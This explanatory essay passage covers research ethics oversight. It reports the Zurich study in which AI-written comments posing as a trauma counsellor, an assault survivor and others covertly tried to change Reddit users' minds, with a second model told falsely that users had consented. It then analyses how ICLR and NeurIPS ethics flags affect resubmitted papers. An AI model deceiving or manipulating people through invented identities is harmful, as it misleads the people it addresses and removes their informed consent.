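At the University of Zurich, a committee reviewed a risky project just as early but had no grant to withhold. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reported that in April 2024 a researcher brought plans for four studies to the arts and social sciences faculty's ethics committee. One would test whether AI could change people's minds on Reddit, a discussion website. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said that such advice was not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for their own work.

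The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta". The forum banned undisclosed AI. Using accounts that looked human, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Some accounts were presented as those of a male survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

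The researchers compared three kinds of comment: generic ones, ones in the forum's own style, and ones tailored to the individual user. To tailor a comment, they had a second AI model study the user's old posts and guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. They falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent, and told it not to worry about ethics. They reported that the AI persuaded people three to six times as often as humans did, with a success rate of 18 per cent for tailored comments and 17 per cent for generic ones. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives about 8 per cent, so they must have calculated those rates another way.

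Nobody told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment until after the data had been collected, and they made it public on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they could not have done the study if they had disclosed the use of AI, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

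At first, the university's committee only gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. Then Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university promised an investigation and stricter review, including coordinating with online communities before experimenting on them. The researchers decided not to publish, "on their own accord," according to the university.

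Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* confirmed that the researchers had not followed the committee's recommendations. The committee had spotted two of the main problems, secrecy and the forum's rules, seven months before the first comment appeared. Zurich's review was competent but failed because it was advisory.

A binding decision might not have worked. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. A university can discipline its employees for defying a committee, but it has much less power over people who have left. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to tailored comments without asking for another review. If so, the committee never assessed the most intrusive part of the study. The committee also later judged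 the risks minimal, so it might have approved the study even with the power to refuse it.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst described what a committee should have checked. She said research without consent can be acceptable if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth having. The researchers must also tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. For a study inside a community, Hurst would also have required permission from whoever looks after it, as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. As a possible alternative method, the moderators pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum. Testing on a copy protects users, but it cannot show whether the model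 would persuade the original posters in a live discussion.

Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. Had it done so, it probably could not have called the study low-risk. Facebook also ran its 2012 experiment on users' moods without their consent, but it only hid posts that real friends had written. In the Zurich study, the invented identities became visible only when the comments appeared, so enforcing a condition set in 2024 would have required someone to check the comments as they were posted.

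### Ethics statements and flags at AI conferences

Conferences can put pressure on researchers that neither Stanford's panel nor Zurich's committee could, because AI careers depend largely on papers at a few selective meetings. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the biggest, began asking authors to discuss the possible good and bad social consequences of their work. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS published ethics guidelines, accepted several papers only on conditions, and rejected one on ethical grounds. No law requires this kind of review, but anyone who wants to publish at the conference must comply with it.

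NeurIPS authors now also complete a checklist, but it can require little of them. Two of the questions on the checklist for *HELICS*, a 2026 paper on generating artificial human genomes, are whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the conference's code of ethics and whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. The researchers answered yes to both, explaining each answer in two or three sentences, and named the misuse of synthetic genomes and incomplete privacy protection as risks. They may have thought hard about those risks, but an author can truthfully answer yes to the second question without doing anything to reduce them.

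Reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics review. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), they tick a box and describe the concern, which might be about privacy, discrimination or harmful uses. The authors can reply to the reviewers in a written rebuttal before the conference decides whether to accept the paper.

### What authors changed after a flag

Kento Nishi and three colleagues studied whether ethics flags change the research itself. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

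The researchers then looked for later versions of those 1,857. Authors often change a paper's title, summary or list of authors before submitting it again, so searching by title alone would have missed many. The researchers searched a large database of scholarly works, found 6,618 candidates, and ranked them by similarity to narrow them to 601. They read each remaining pair and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project. For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

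| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 370 of the 446 cases (83 per cent), the authors had left the methods and procedures in question unchanged. In the other 76, they had made changes such as removing identifying details, obtaining consent or IRB review, restricting access to data, or adding safety tests.

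To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of those concessions were missing from the paper's next version. The researchers attribute this to when reviewers have influence. During the discussion, a reviewer can still raise a paper's score, so authors have a reason to agree. After a rejection, those reviewers have no further say, and the next conference appoints new ones who may never learn of the concern.

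The new reviewers may not think of it themselves. In most of the 25 histories only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical problem. Suppose each reviewer has a one-in-five chance of raising a particular concern. The chance that all four reviewers at the next conference miss it is then

0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent.

An author who finds the concern unconvincing, or expensive to fix, can therefore reasonably hope that it will not come up again.

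Three of the 25 authors the team contacted agreed to an interview. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another likened the process to a coin flip. The third had cut the disputed part of a paper, rewritten its introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. This author still saw the main criticism as a matter of presentation. Three interviews are too few to represent the field, but the accounts fit the pattern in the table.

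### How far the ICLR figures can be trusted

The finding is strong for the 446 papers but much weaker for ethics flags in general, because the researchers could not trace the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors may have dropped a project because of the flag, which would also be a substantive change. If authors changed nothing in the 1,411 untraced papers, they made substantive changes in 76 of 1,857 cases, or 4 per cent. If they abandoned all 1,411 because of the flag, the share would be 80 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but the overall share depends more on the untraced papers than on the traced ones.

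The search method may also have biased the result. It ranked candidates by how closely their titles, authors and summaries matched the original, so a thoroughly redesigned paper was harder to find than an unchanged one.

The study also leaves out accepted papers. Subtracting the 1,857 from the 2,498 leaves 641 flagged papers that ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors had the most reason to keep their promises, because the conference could still check the final version, as NeurIPS could when it accepted papers conditionally. The study therefore measures how authors responded to flags when they had the least reason to act on them.

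The researchers also did not trace unflagged papers for comparison. Authors often add experiments or tidy up their data between conferences without a flag prompting them. Flags would look quite useful if only 2 per cent of unflagged papers had similar changes, but would have had no visible effect on the traced papers if 17 per cent did. It would also help to know how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. If they ignore most technical criticism too, the weakness lies in peer review generally rather than in its handling of ethics.

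Some of the 217 unchanged papers may have needed no change. In six of the 25 histories, the researchers found that the authors already had a relevant safeguard in place, but the 25 were not a random sample, so that proportion can't be generalized. Rewording can also be the right remedy if the complaint was that the authors had overstated their claims or failed to mention a limitation. The study could not count researchers who designed a safer project because they expected an ethics review.

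### Proposals for conferences

Nishi and colleagues propose three reforms. The first is to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, since authors dismiss criticism they think rests on a misunderstanding. This should make flags more convincing, though specialists may share assumptions an outsider would question. Stanford's panel avoids choosing between specialists and outsiders by using one reader from the field and one from elsewhere.

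They also want conferences to hold an ethics review before the full paper is written, while authors can still change how they collect data. Stanford's review comes at about that stage. But a conference that asked every author for an early submission would soon have more to review than the 4,000 proposals that worried Magnus. It could instead ask for early submissions only from projects that involve, for example, personal data or experiments on people without their knowledge.

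Their main proposal is that authors resubmitting a paper should tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag. The authors would give the flag's category and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would reassess the issue, while the ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier review, its scores or where it took place. The second conference could reach a different conclusion, so a mistaken flag would not count against a paper permanently.

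This would remove much of the benefit of waiting for new reviewers, while placing little burden on authors who had fixed the problem. It resembles the idea of making researchers who can choose their own IRB disclose earlier refusals. It depends on authors being honest, and those who expect trouble have a reason not to disclose. Conferences could check papers that had come from ICLR against its public reviews. They could not check most papers rejected by NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning this way, because those conferences release rejected papers only if the authors agree.
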